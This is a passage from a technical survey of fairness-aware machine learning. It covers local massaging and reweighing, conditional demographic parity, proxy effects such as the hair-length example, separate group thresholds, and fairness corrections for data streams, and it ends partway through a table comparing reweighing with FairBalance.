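The averaging rule makes the problem worse when a part contains very few people of one sex. Suppose the part for husbands has 1,000 men, 450 of them with high incomes, and one woman with a low income, entered by mistake. The men's rate is 45% and the women's is zero, so the target is 22.5%, and local massaging takes the favourable label from 225 men because of one record. A similar effect may explain the poor result for the relationship attribute in the Adult dataset, where categories such as husband and wife contain hardly anyone of the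 other sex.

Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest grouping similar people instead of identical ones. They used k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts records into a chosen number of groups with similar attributes, and treated the group as the explanatory attribute. To keep sex from influencing the groups, they left out sex and three attributes closely related to it (relationship, marital status and occupation). They also left out income, the label. With 5 to 16 groups, the global methods again overcorrected, while the local ones removed the unexplained difference and kept reasonable accuracy.

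However, clustering treats every attribute it uses as a legitimate explanation. Race and native country were still in the data, so a difference between men and women could count as explained partly because the groups differed by race. Žliobaitė and colleagues offered the clustering only as an illustration and left the best way of grouping people to later work.

Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders developed the methods further in a 2013 journal article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, which covers one or more explanatory attributes and tests them on synthetic and real data. The 2011 paper says that the local methods remove exactly the bad discrimination. The article is slightly more cautious, saying that they remove "almost exclusively the undesirable discrimination".

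### A test of the local methods with causal graphs (2016)

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, argue that splitting the data by one attribute can show discrimination where there is none or hide discrimination that exists. In their first example, a university accepts 20% of low-scoring applicants to computer science and 40% to electrical engineering, and 50% and 70% of high-scoring applicants. These rates are the same for men and women, but three-quarters of the women apply to computer science and three-quarters of the men to electrical engineering. If the applicants are split by test score alone, women's acceptance rate is therefore 10 percentage points lower than men's in both groups, at 25% against 35% for low scorers and 55% against 65% for high scorers. Local massaging based on this split would promote women and demote men even though the university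 treated them equally.

Žliobaitė and colleagues would not have chosen test score here, because they require an explanatory attribute to be related to the sensitive one, and men and women in this example have the same scores. In the second example, women and men have about the same acceptance rate within each subject. Among low-scoring applicants to computer science, the university accepts 30% of women and 36% of men. Among high-scoring applicants, it accepts 50% of women and 40% of men. These differences cancel out, so splitting the data by subject would not reveal them. The conditions set by Žliobaitė and colleagues also exclude subject, because women and men apply to each subject at the same rate. Leaving the data whole would not reveal the differences either, because the overall acceptance rates are also equal, at about 43%.

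Zhang and colleagues use a causal graph to decide which attributes to split by. They find the attributes that directly affect the decision, apart from the sensitive one, and compare men and women within every combination of their values. A difference of 5 points or more in either direction counts as discrimination, a threshold they take from British legislation of 1975. They then tested the local methods by applying them to one attribute after another and counting the subgroups that still had such a difference:

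| Data | Subgroups | Over the threshold originally | After local massaging | After local preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 376 | 139 | 97 | 108 |
| Dutch census | 12 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Their own label-changing method, which by design brings every subgroup within the threshold, altered 790 records in Adult, compared with 31,506 for local massaging and 14,962 for local preferential sampling. If they followed the published pseudocode, its halved numbers may partly explain why sampling did worse.

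The comparison puts the local methods at a disadvantage. Žliobaitė and colleagues designed them for one agreed explanatory attribute, or for a grouping that combines several, and correcting for one attribute after another can undo the earlier corrections. With 376 subgroups, some differences of 5 points will also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a looser test that allows a few subgroups to exceed the threshold. Their own method depends on having the right causal graph. So that the software could build one for Adult in reasonable time, they reduced every attribute to two values (two age groups, for example), which meant that people in the same subgroup could still be quite different.

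### A local form of reweighing

Žliobaitė and colleagues did not propose a local form of reweighing, but one follows easily from their target rates. Within each part, the weights are:

weight of a + record = target rate / group's own rate

weight of a − record = (1 − target rate) / (1 − group's own rate)

In the second university example this gives:

| Applicants | Own rate | Target rate | Weight of + | Weight of − |
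|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, medicine | 15% | 20% | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Men, medicine | 25% | 20% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Women, computer science | 35% | 40% | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| Men, computer science | 45% | 40% | 0.89 | 1.09 |

The 120 women accepted for medicine now count as 160, and the 680 rejected count as 640. The weighted acceptance rates are the same as after local massaging, with an explainable gap of 12 points and no unexplained gap.

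Running the ordinary reweighing formula separately on each programme's data gives different weights, because the formula keeps the programme's pooled acceptance rate. An accepted woman in medicine gets a weight of 0.17/0.15 = 1.13 instead of 1.33. Men and women still have equal weighted acceptance rates within each programme, but the overall gap is 15.6 points instead of 12. Which weights are better depends, like the choice of fair rate, on whether each programme has a fixed number of places.

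A user of AIF360 can get the second set of weights by splitting the table by programme and reweighing each part. Adding the programme to the list of sensitive attributes would not work, because the software would then give all four combinations of sex and programme the same weighted rate of 30%, which would also remove the legitimate difference between the programmes.

Splitting the data makes empty cells more likely, which reweighing can't handle. Equal rates in the weighted data also don't guarantee equal predictions. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, ordinary reweighing roughly halved the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, for instance from 4.1 to 2.1 points. A local version would probably leave some of the unexplained difference too.

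### Conditional demographic parity

Researchers now usually call the goal of these methods conditional demographic parity, or conditional statistical parity. A model satisfies it if its output is independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same values of the legitimate attributes. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, trace the idea to the papers of 2011 and 2013. Their definition omits those papers' second condition, that each part must keep a suitable overall rate, so the admissions committee that cut medicine's acceptance rate to 10% would satisfy it.

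Conditional parity does not imply ordinary parity, or the other way round. The fair university, for example, satisfies conditional parity despite an overall gap of 12 points. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) calls conditional parity strictly stronger. The paper studies counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to the other group, and shows that this reduces to conditional parity once the causal model is fixed. The claim that conditional parity is stronger makes sense if the variables held constant are background factors unrelated to the sensitive attribute, but it is false for explanatory attributes such as choice of programme.

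Several recent works apply the measure outside training data. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) considers it for checking systems in use, and suggests that it may suit them better than demographic parity when background factors are known to affect the outcome. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that legal scholars proposed it to match the European Court of Justice's "gold standard" for assessing discrimination.

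In insurance, conditional parity means that people with the same legitimate risk factors pay the same on average, whatever their group. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) says that a legitimate factor must reflect real differences in expected losses and must not stand in for a protected attribute. The legitimate factors can vary with the type of insurance, and if there are none, conditional parity becomes ordinary demographic parity. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) points out, in a discussion of generative models, that the definition cannot be used to decide which factors are legitimate.

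*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the groups' whole price distributions must match, and reports that the major regulatory proposals use it. A looser version allows the groups' prices to differ by a set ratio. In practice, testers often use a regression to estimate the average price gap after adjusting for legitimate factors. This assumes that the gap is the same for every value of those factors. In Zhang and colleagues' second example, the gap varies, and a regression could show no discrimination because women's disadvantage at low scores offsets their advantage at high ones.

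### Later methods

Ghassemi and colleagues describe two simple ways to achieve conditional parity. The first gives the model only the legitimate attributes, but its predictions may then be poor. The second splits the data by those attributes and applies a method for ordinary parity within each part, as the local methods do. This can work well with a few large parts, but not with many small ones.

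Their alternative keeps the data together and changes the training process. Training penalizes differences between the groups, and the user chooses how heavily this penalty counts against prediction errors. One version, FairLeap, compares the two groups' distributions of scores at each level of the legitimate attribute, then averages the differences. One option weights each level by the average of its shares in the two groups, as in the 2011 formula for the unexplained difference. The other version, FairBiT, measures how much one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, with a penalty large enough to prevent matching people at different levels. On several real datasets, both methods generally gave better combinations of fairness and predictive performance than competing methods. Neither requires a person's group as an input when making a decision.

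Other researchers have continued to correct the data. In *Capuchin* (2019), the user sorts the attributes into admissible and inadmissible ones, with the sensitive attribute among the inadmissible. The method then changes the training data until the inadmissible attributes have no relation to the label among people with the same admissible attributes. According to *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), it does this by inserting and deleting whole records, and on Adult it reduced the effect of sex after controlling for admissible attributes with every classifier tested. The approach resembles local preferential sampling, but it also prevents other attributes from serving as proxies for sex.

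An attribute is hard to classify as admissible or inadmissible when it carries both kinds of information. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a town that depends on one large factory. If the factory is about to close, an applicant's zip code helps predict whether they will repay a loan, but it may also reveal their race. Treating zip code as inadmissible to keep out the information about race also throws away the information about the factory.

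Their method, LatentPre, adds a hidden attribute to represent the legitimate information, here the local economy. The hidden attribute affects both zip code and repayment but is independent of race. An algorithm estimates it from the recorded data, then adjusts the data so that zip code no longer affects the label directly. Zheng and colleagues report a consistently good balance between fairness and predictive usefulness. The method's weak point is its assumption that the hidden attribute is independent of race. If the factory employed mostly people of one race, its closure would be a legitimate reason for lenders to expect more defaults, but the hidden attribute could not fully represent it because the closure would be related to race.

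## Using group membership in training but not in decisions (2017–2022)

Massaging and reweighing require each person's group membership during training. Kamiran and Calders assumed in 2012 that the finished model should make decisions without that information, because using it could itself amount to reverse discrimination. This approach seemed to shrink the gap between the groups without giving anyone grounds to complain that the model had treated them differently because of their sex, since sex was not one of its inputs.

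Kamiran and Calders knew that withholding the attribute could reduce accuracy, because the model would have less information. They repeated their census tests with sex as an input to the final model and got very similar results. This may mean that withholding sex barely reduces accuracy, or that withholding it has little effect of any kind because the relationship column often reveals it anyway.

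### Hair length as a substitute for sex

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argued that decisions often still depend on a person's group even when the group isn't an input. If a person's group z can be computed from their other attributes x, so that z = g(x), then any rule f(x, z) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)). The rewritten rule is formally group-blind but makes exactly the same decisions.

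Other attributes rarely reveal group membership perfectly. When they reveal it partly, a model trained to equalize rates between groups gives extra weight to any attribute that correlates with membership, even an irrelevant one. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on experience, with a 5% chance of being hired after 9 years and a 99% chance after 12. Women had an average of 5 years of experience, and men had 11. Women also had longer hair, about 17 cm compared with 8 cm for men, but hair length had not affected hiring.

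Lipton and colleagues compared two hiring models. The first, trained in the ordinary way, was 96% accurate and selected women at 26% of the men's rate. The second was trained with a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the correlation between sex and the model's output. It selected women at 105% of the men's rate by giving higher scores to applicants with long hair, but its accuracy was 74%.

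A simplified rule shows who gains and who loses. The average woman has 6 years less experience than the average man and nearly 10 cm more hair, so counting each centimetre as 0.6 years of experience roughly evens out the sexes. Suppose the rule hires anyone with a total of at least 16:

| Applicant | Experience | Hair | Total | Hired on experience alone | Hired by the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
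| Woman | 7 years | 20 cm | 19 | No | Yes |
| Woman | 12 years | 5 cm | 15 | Yes | No |
| Man | 8 years | 15 cm | 17 | No | Yes |
| Man | 12 years | 5 cm | 15 | Yes | No |

The short-haired man loses a job he would have got on experience, which is the kind of harm that critics of equal rates expect. The short-haired woman loses hers too, although the correction was supposed to help women, because the rule can't distinguish her from the man.

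Lipton and colleagues call the hair-length case a toy example, and an employer would have no good reason to include hair length. Leaving out irrelevant attributes would prevent this result, but many relevant attributes also correlate with sex. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how a model could equalize admission rates by favouring applicants in sub-fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This would put women who applied to study machine learning at a disadvantage.

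### Why separate thresholds are more accurate

Lipton and colleagues also proved that, among all rules that limit the gap between the groups' acceptance rates to a given size, the most accurate one uses a separate threshold for each group. Once the two rates are fixed, the most accurate rule accepts the people in each group who are most likely to deserve a +. A group-blind rule with the same rates either makes the same choices or accepts someone less likely to deserve a + over someone more likely in the same group. If it accepts a woman with a 40% chance of deserving a + instead of a woman with a 60% chance, the expected number of correct decisions about the two falls from 1.2 to 0.8.

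The theorem covers every group-blind rule, so it applies to models trained on massaged or reweighed data without the sensitive attribute. It doesn't quantify how much accuracy these models lose. It also assumes the probabilities are known exactly, and it measures accuracy against the recorded labels, which may be biased.

The best rule replaces a single threshold with one for each sex, which accepts the highest-scoring rejected women and rejects the lowest-scoring accepted men. Massaging changes the labels of these same people, but then trains a second model to reproduce the new labels, usually without the sex column. When that column is left out, the model has to use the other columns to separate the promoted women from men with similar scores.

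Lipton and colleagues tested the argument on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing the labels of a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The other attributes, such as country, interests and test scores, were weak predictors of sex. A model that used them to predict sex gave a random woman a higher probability of being female than a random man only 59% of the time.

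On the half of the applications used as test data, the method by Zafar and colleagues changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection. Five of the 43 students were women whose other attributes were more typical of men. Many of the students who gained a place were men with attributes more typical of women. The method raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of the men's rate to 77.6%, and could not raise it further. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

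Five women is a small number, and 78.3% is hardly better than 77.6%. The ceiling is the more serious problem, and it appeared again on some of the five public datasets that Lipton and colleagues tested. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's:

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Group-blind method | Separate thresholds, same accuracy as the group-blind method |
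|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% |

On two datasets, the group-blind method made the gap slightly wider. Lipton and colleagues attribute part of its poor performance to an approximation in this particular method, so the table can't show how well massaging or reweighing would have done. They cite massaging but did not test either technique.

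### A direct test of massaging

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested massaging on neural networks that classify photographs of faces. In one task, the networks predicted whether a celebrity's photograph was labelled "attractive", with sex as the sensitive attribute. The networks received only the photographs as input.

The researchers first tested how accurately a simple classifier could predict a person's sex from a network's last internal layer. Its accuracy generally rose with the number of labels massaging had changed, which showed that training towards equal rates had made the networks separate men from women more sharply.

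Next they built a model that adds two scores, one for attractiveness and one for the person's apparent sex, and adjusted it to imitate the massaged network. When they replaced each person's sex score with a typical score for the other sex, up to 35% of the predictions changed with the strongest massaging. By comparison, about 7% of predictions changed when they took a network corrected by another fairness method and retrained it from a different random starting point. The massaged network therefore behaved much as if it had separate thresholds for men and women.

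Massaging was also less reliable than using separate thresholds for each sex. Separate thresholds could cut the gap between the sexes by 80% in all eight tasks that Lohaus and colleagues compared, whereas massaging did so in only four. When both succeeded, their accuracy was similar.

Photographs are an extreme case, because a network can recognize sex from them with about 98% accuracy, while a table of loan applicants usually reveals less. The imitation was also imperfect, so the 35% describes the network's overall behaviour and doesn't prove that any particular person got a different decision because of their sex. Lohaus and colleagues claim this only for some methods on some datasets, and they didn't test reweighing.

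### Direct and induced discrimination

Grabowicz and colleagues put the hair-length problem in causal terms. They ask what would happen to a decision if someone changed a person's group and kept everything else the same. Let Y(x, z) be the outcome after setting the group to z and the other attributes to x. The direct effect of changing the group from z to z′ is then:

direct effect = E[Y(x, z′) − Y(x, z)]

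The symbol E means the average over random variation in the outcome. Direct discrimination occurs when this effect is not zero for some x and the law forbids group membership from influencing that kind of decision. A new model induces discrimination when it changes the influence of an attribute associated with the group, compared with a decision process free of discrimination. In the loan example, a model that learns from the biased clerk's decisions without the race column changes the influence of zip code in this way. Hair length is a similar case, since its influence went from zero to 0.6 years of experience per centimetre.

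Grabowicz and colleagues measure these influences in two ways. The first, the marginal direct effect, is the average change in a model's output when one attribute changes and the other attributes keep values drawn from the whole population. The second, SHAP, is a common tool for explaining models. It divides each prediction among the attributes by averaging what each one adds to every combination of the others.

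They used both measures to compare several fairness methods, including reweighing but not massaging. One test used synthetic data that contained no discrimination. The label depended on one legitimate attribute that correlated with group membership. A second attribute had no effect on the label, but they gradually increased its correlation with the group.

In this test, reweighing produced reverse discrimination, and so did calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method that evens out a chosen type of error between the groups. Both methods let group membership directly influence the predictions, to offset a legitimate difference. Methods that impose a fairness limit during training gave more weight to the irrelevant attribute as its correlation with the group grew. Lipton and colleagues had found the same effect with hair length, using a different method.

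Grabowicz and colleagues let the reweighed model use group membership when it made predictions, which Kamiran and Calders had ruled out for real decisions. The result still confirms that reweighing can put reverse discrimination into fair training data, as in the example of the fair university, but it doesn't show how much would remain in a group-blind model, or whether such a model would use the irrelevant attribute instead.

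When the synthetic labels contained direct discrimination, reweighing performed relatively well. The model could use group membership to counteract the bias, which kept the influence of the legitimate attributes stable and accuracy high.

### Learning the bias in order to remove it

Grabowicz and colleagues propose a remedy that also uses group membership in training but not in decisions. They first train a model with the sensitive attribute included, so that it captures the bias through that attribute instead of through a proxy. To make a decision, they calculate what the model would predict for the person as a member of each group, whatever the person's actual group, and average the predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population. In the loan example, neither race nor zip code influences the interest, and applicants with the same salary pay the same amount.

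The method is similar to the local methods of Žliobaitė and colleagues. In their second university example, a model that knew each applicant's sex and programme would learn separate acceptance rates for men and women in each programme. Since half of the applicants are women, averaging the two rates within each programme gives exactly the targets of local massaging, which leave the explainable gap in place.

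The remedy therefore won't satisfy anyone who wants equal rates across groups. On three real datasets (Adult, German Credit and the COMPAS criminal records), most of the other methods left a smaller gap between the groups but were generally less accurate. In the hair-length example, where past hiring depended only on experience, the remedy would change nothing, and women would still get jobs at about a quarter of the men's rate.

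The guarantees of Grabowicz and colleagues' method also depend on the other attributes being fair. If past discrimination has lowered some applicants' salaries, a lender has to correct the salaries first, or the loan model will pass the discrimination on. Grabowicz and colleagues also assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the attributes and the decision, and they tested only simple logistic models.

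### Open thresholds or hidden substitutes

One argument for separate thresholds is that they are more honest. Lipton and colleagues point out that policymakers can compare two thresholds and discuss whether the difference is reasonable, whereas the settings of a group-blind method are hard to interpret. Separate thresholds also leave the estimated probabilities unchanged, and they can be set so that no member of the deprived group loses a favourable decision. A group-blind method gives its users a reason to collect attributes that predict group membership but are unrelated to merit, because these make equal rates easier to reach.

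Calders himself has moved closer to this view. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) prove in *Reranking individuals* that a separate threshold for each group is enough to undo bias that has not changed the order of people within each group. Suppose women's recorded chances of a high income are 10% lower than they should be, so that a woman who deserves a score of 0.5 gets 0.45. Thresholds of 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women undo the bias. The researchers see no practical reason to use any other method in such cases.

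Many methods nevertheless reorder people within a group. One method trains a model against an adversary that predicts people's sex. On the Adult dataset, it reversed the order of about one in nine pairs of women. Goethals and colleagues didn't test massaging or reweighing. They accept that reordering can be justified if bias has affected some members of a group more than others. For example, an employer who penalized mothers more than other women would have put the women in the wrong order, and no threshold could correct that. Correcting it would require information about the extra penalty, but massaging by sex takes its order from a ranker trained on the same biased decisions.

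Critics can still object that group-specific thresholds openly treat people differently by group when decisions are made. Evidence from face classification suggests that massaging may sometimes do much the same thing less visibly, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. Some people may reasonably prefer a rule that gives everyone with the same recorded attributes the same decision, even if it needs proxies for group membership to equalize the rates.

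Often the decision-maker can't use the applicant's group, because it is unknown or the law forbids using it. Massaging and reweighing can still be used if the training data records group membership. The remedy by Grabowicz and colleagues and a post-processing method in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) also work without using the applicant's group in decisions. Hou and Zhang show that group-blind methods unavoidably perform worse because of errors in guessing the missing attribute. If the permitted gap between the groups is too small, even the best group-blind method may be unable to make useful predictions.

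## Correcting data that arrives over time (2019–2022)

In their original form, massaging and reweighing correct a fixed dataset once, before training, so the correction can become wrong as a bank's applicants change over the following years. Suppose women's acceptance rate in the bank's old records is 20 percentage points below men's, and the correction raises women's rate by 10 points and lowers men's by 10. If the gap among later applicants is only 5 points, perhaps because women's incomes have risen, the same correction puts women 15 points ahead. Vegter's tests on credit card data showed this kind of overcorrection when the amount of bias changed after training.

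Stream learners keep training as new records arrive, so they can adapt to concept drift, which is a change in the patterns a model has learned. But if the new labels are biased, the model will learn the bias again, even if someone corrected the first dataset. Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi (2019), in *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification*, give the example of the European Union, where the arrival of refugees and migration between member states changed the non-native population, which may have affected racial discrimination in the job market. They propose repeating the correction as new data arrives. Kulbach, Cazzonelli and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective of the Tutorial on Opportunities and Challenges of Online Deep Learning*, count this among the first proposals of its kind.

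### One chunk at a time

The method divides the stream into chunks, which had 1,000 records each in the experiments, and handles each chunk in four steps:

1. The current model predicts the labels.
2. Once the recorded labels arrive, the method calculates the discrimination score of the predictions.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, ε, the method massages or reweighs the chunk.
4. The model trains on the chunk.

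The formulas for massaging and reweighing are the same as for a fixed dataset, with the chunk in place of the whole table. The paper is less clear about which labels determine M, the number of label changes in each group. It defines its four cells by predicted label and reports that the number of changes varied with how much the model discriminated. If M comes from the predictions, massaging may overcorrect the chunk. Suppose a chunk contains 500 women and 500 men, the recorded labels favour men by 20 points, and the predictions favour them by 30. M is then 0.3 × 500 × 500/1,000 = 75 instead of 50, and the corrected labels favour women by 10 points.

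Iosifidis and colleagues tested four strategies for updating the model:

| Strategy | If the score exceeds ε | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model, train on every chunk | Train the model on the corrected chunk | Train it on the original chunk |
| Reset the model, train on every chunk | Train a new model on the corrected chunk | Train the current model on the original chunk |
| Keep the model, train only on corrected chunks | Train the model on the corrected chunk | Don't train |
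| Reset the model, train only on corrected chunks | Train a new model on the corrected chunk | Don't train |

Resetting is a precaution, since a model can still discriminate after training on corrected data. Training only on corrected chunks puts more emphasis on fairness, but the model adapts more slowly to drift.

### Results on census records and simulated data

The experiments used four learners: naive Bayes, a decision tree that grows as records arrive (a Hoeffding tree), an ensemble of up to ten such trees, and a nearest-neighbour classifier that looks for the ten most similar records in the previous chunk. The threshold was zero. For comparison, Iosifidis and colleagues also ran the learners without the sensitive attribute and, separately, reset them after each sign of discrimination without correcting the data.

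In the first test, the models received the census income data in file order. Massaging with nearest neighbours gave the lowest discrimination, reducing it from 19% to 4% while lowering accuracy by about one percentage point. This result came from the two strategies that train only on corrected chunks, but the choice of chunks can't have mattered much, because the models discriminated in almost every one. Keeping the model generally worked better than resetting it, probably because resetting discarded too much of what the model had learned.

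The second test used a simulated stream of 200,000 records. The attributes shifted at 20 random points, and the bias varied between 0 and 30 percentage points. Most of the uncorrected models stayed accurate through the shifts, but they discriminated, in some cases more than the data did. Nearest neighbours with massaging again discriminated least, this time when the model trained on every chunk. It was slightly less accurate than without correction. A Hoeffding tree lost accuracy when four shifts came within 14 chunks. Naive Bayes continued to discriminate in both tests.

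Massaging did better than reweighing overall. Iosifidis and colleagues suggest this is because massaging changes selected individuals near the decision boundary, while reweighing treats everyone in a cell alike. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that their nearest-neighbour classifier, which gave massaging its best results, ignores weights, so reweighing could not have helped it. Vegter found massaging more effective with four learners that do use weights, so the advantage may still be real.

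### A trigger that ignores overshoot

The method corrects a chunk only if the score is above the threshold, meaning the favoured group is ahead. If the model has overshot and the score is −10 points, the method does nothing. The experiments did not test what happens next, so any account of it is an inference from the rule.

With the two strategies that train on every chunk, the model keeps learning from the original labels. If these still favour men, the overshoot will gradually disappear. If the population has changed so much that the labels now favour women, the model will learn the new bias and the method won't correct it.

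The strategies that train only on corrected chunks are riskier. A model that has overshot stops learning, so it will keep favouring women until the applicants change enough to push the score above the threshold. Until then, it also won't adapt to any other change, such as a recession that makes some borrowers less likely to repay.

Chance has a smaller effect in the same direction. Suppose a chunk has 500 women and 500 men, each with a 30% chance of a favourable label. The score will typically be about 3 points above or below zero. With a threshold of zero, the method corrects only the chunks in which men happen to be ahead. If the model's predictions vary in the same way as the labels, and the model trains on every chunk, its training data will favour women by about 1 point on average.

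The published tests were unlikely to reveal any of this, because men were ahead in almost every chunk of the census data and the simulated bias never favoured the deprived group. The obvious remedy is to ignore the sign of the score and correct any chunk where the gap is too large. Reweighing would need no other change, but massaging would have to swap the groups' roles.

### Counting every decision since the start

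Small differences in individual chunks can add up over time, so Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, calculate the discrimination score from all of a model's decisions so far. Their method, FABBOO, does not change the labels. When the score shows discrimination against women, it works out how many more acceptances would have closed the gap and lowers the threshold for women accordingly.

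The same paper retested chunk-based massaging, with much worse results than in 2019. On all nine datasets, massaging led to more discrimination than an ensemble with no fairness correction. Discrimination was 23.7 points against 17.8 on Adult, and 52.1 against 5.6 on a set of loan records. Iosifidis and colleagues blame the method's short-term focus, but this doesn't explain why a correction would make discrimination nine times worse on the loan records. The software may have changed labels in the wrong direction. The retest also used decision trees, whereas the best result in 2019 came from nearest neighbours.

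FABBOO's score averaged 0.66 points across the nine datasets. A variant that considered only the latest 1,000 records sometimes overshot, scoring −3.1 on the law school data and −6.4 on the loan data. FABBOO has a one-sided trigger, like the chunk method, and assumes that the deprived group never changes. Iosifidis and colleagues say it avoided reverse discrimination in their experiments, but they plan to let it adjust the other group's threshold too.

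A cumulative score can create reverse discrimination because later applicants have to make up for earlier decisions. Suppose a model has accepted 20% of 5,000 women and 30% of 5,000 men. If another 5,000 of each apply, the cumulative score can return to zero only if the model now accepts women at a rate 10 points higher than men's. Men in the second group then lose places to offset an advantage that went to men in the first. FABBOO limits this by reacting as soon as the gap exceeds 0.01 points, so a large gap should rarely build up.

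### Methods that correct in both directions

The first online methods to treat discrimination against either group alike changed the learning algorithm instead of the data. Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, modified the Hoeffding tree to prefer splits that reduce discrimination. They ignored the sign of the discrimination score in each branch. If men are 10 points ahead in one branch and women are 10 points ahead in another of the same size, discrimination counts as 10 points, whereas signed scores would cancel out. Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Online Decision Trees with Fairness*, explain that ignoring the sign is meant to capture reverse discrimination. The effect on Adult was modest, with discrimination falling from 22.6 points to 16.3 and accuracy from 83.9% to 81.8%.

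Badar, Fisichella and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naïve Bayes*, correct for discrimination in either direction. Their naive Bayes model stores the number of women and men with each label. If the cumulative score rises above ε, the method moves 0.1% of the rejected women's total to the accepted women's, and 0.1% of the accepted men's total to the rejected men's. If the score falls below −ε, it does the reverse. This amounts to massaging the totals without choosing any individuals. The method repeats the adjustment after every new record until the score is back within the limits.

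They tested it on eight datasets, of which these four had the largest remaining scores. All the figures are cumulative discrimination scores in percentage points:

| Dataset | Naive Bayes, no correction | Naive Bayes, two-sided | FABBOO | Chunk-based massaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 5.83 | −0.58 | 1.10 | 8.08 |
| Loans | 5.34 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 52.13 |
| COMPAS | 43.83 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 46.58 |
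| KDD Census (income) | 14.14 | −0.07 | 0.13 | 15.80 |

On Adult, the two-sided method reduced the discrimination score from 38.94 to 0.05. Balanced accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 78.6%, although this version also gave extra weight to the rarer label. Moving 1% of the totals at a time removed discrimination almost immediately but lowered balanced accuracy to 75.1%, while moving 0.001% at a time had no visible effect on discrimination.

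The two-sided method came closer to zero than FABBOO on all eight datasets. But FABBOO finished above zero every time, so this doesn't prove that the second direction was necessary. Five of the datasets were also static, and Badar and colleagues shuffled them into a random order, so the population in them never changed.

The method requires the model to know an applicant's sex when it makes a decision, a drawback that massaging was meant to avoid. This is because the changed totals affect predictions mainly through the factor by which naive Bayes multiplies the odds for each sex.

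A two-sided trigger also can't detect unequal treatment of comparable people when the overall rates are equal. Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, retested FABBOO on Adult and found that the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by only 0.2 points overall, but by 18.4 points among people who actually had high incomes. Their method, CFSMOTE, creates artificial records for whichever of the four combinations of group and label are too small, so users don't have to specify which group is deprived. It also discards any record whose predicted label would change if the person's sex were different. CFSMOTE reduced the gap among high earners to 2.3 points but left an overall gap of 20.8 points, slightly larger than the gap in the data.

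Wang, Saxena and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, also add artificial records and watch for changes in both fairness and accuracy. They warn that equal overall rates can give favourable outcomes to people who don't deserve them, so they also measure the gap among deserving people. Their published procedure still adds records to improve fairness only when the score is on one side of a threshold.

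Reweighing can work without a trigger. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) calculate the usual weights from moving averages that emphasize recent records, and limit how large or small a weight can become. If the favoured group changes, the weights change with it. In most of 16 simulated loan scenarios, the method was fairer than no correction, but it never ranked first or second for fairness among the five approaches. Every scenario was designed to favour the same group, so the tests did not show how quickly the weights would adapt if the other group became favoured.

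## Who bears the errors after reweighing (2021–2026)

Equal acceptance rates don't guarantee that a model treats deserving people in both groups alike, so many later researchers compare error rates instead. A well-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Fairness-Aware Data Preprocessing for Classification Tasks* (González Zelaya, 2022) describes a 2016 finding by the news organization ProPublica that the program was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants COMPAS predicted would reoffend, Black defendants did so at a higher rate than white defendants, which was also true of the same data.

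ProPublica's standard was equalized odds, which requires equal false negative and false positive rates across groups. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) adopts it because a perfect model always satisfies it but may not satisfy demographic parity. This reasoning assumes the labels are right.

### FairBalance

FairBalance is a variant of reweighing that aims at equal error rates. Its weight is the size of the group divided by the size of the cell:

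weight = records in the group / records in the cell

Reweighing multiplies this by the label's share of all records, so FairBalance simply leaves out the last step. For the ten job applicants, the two methods give:

| Cell | Records | Weight, reweighing | Weight, FairBalance | Total, reweighing | Total, FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2 | 5 |
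| Accepted men | 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 3 | 5 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

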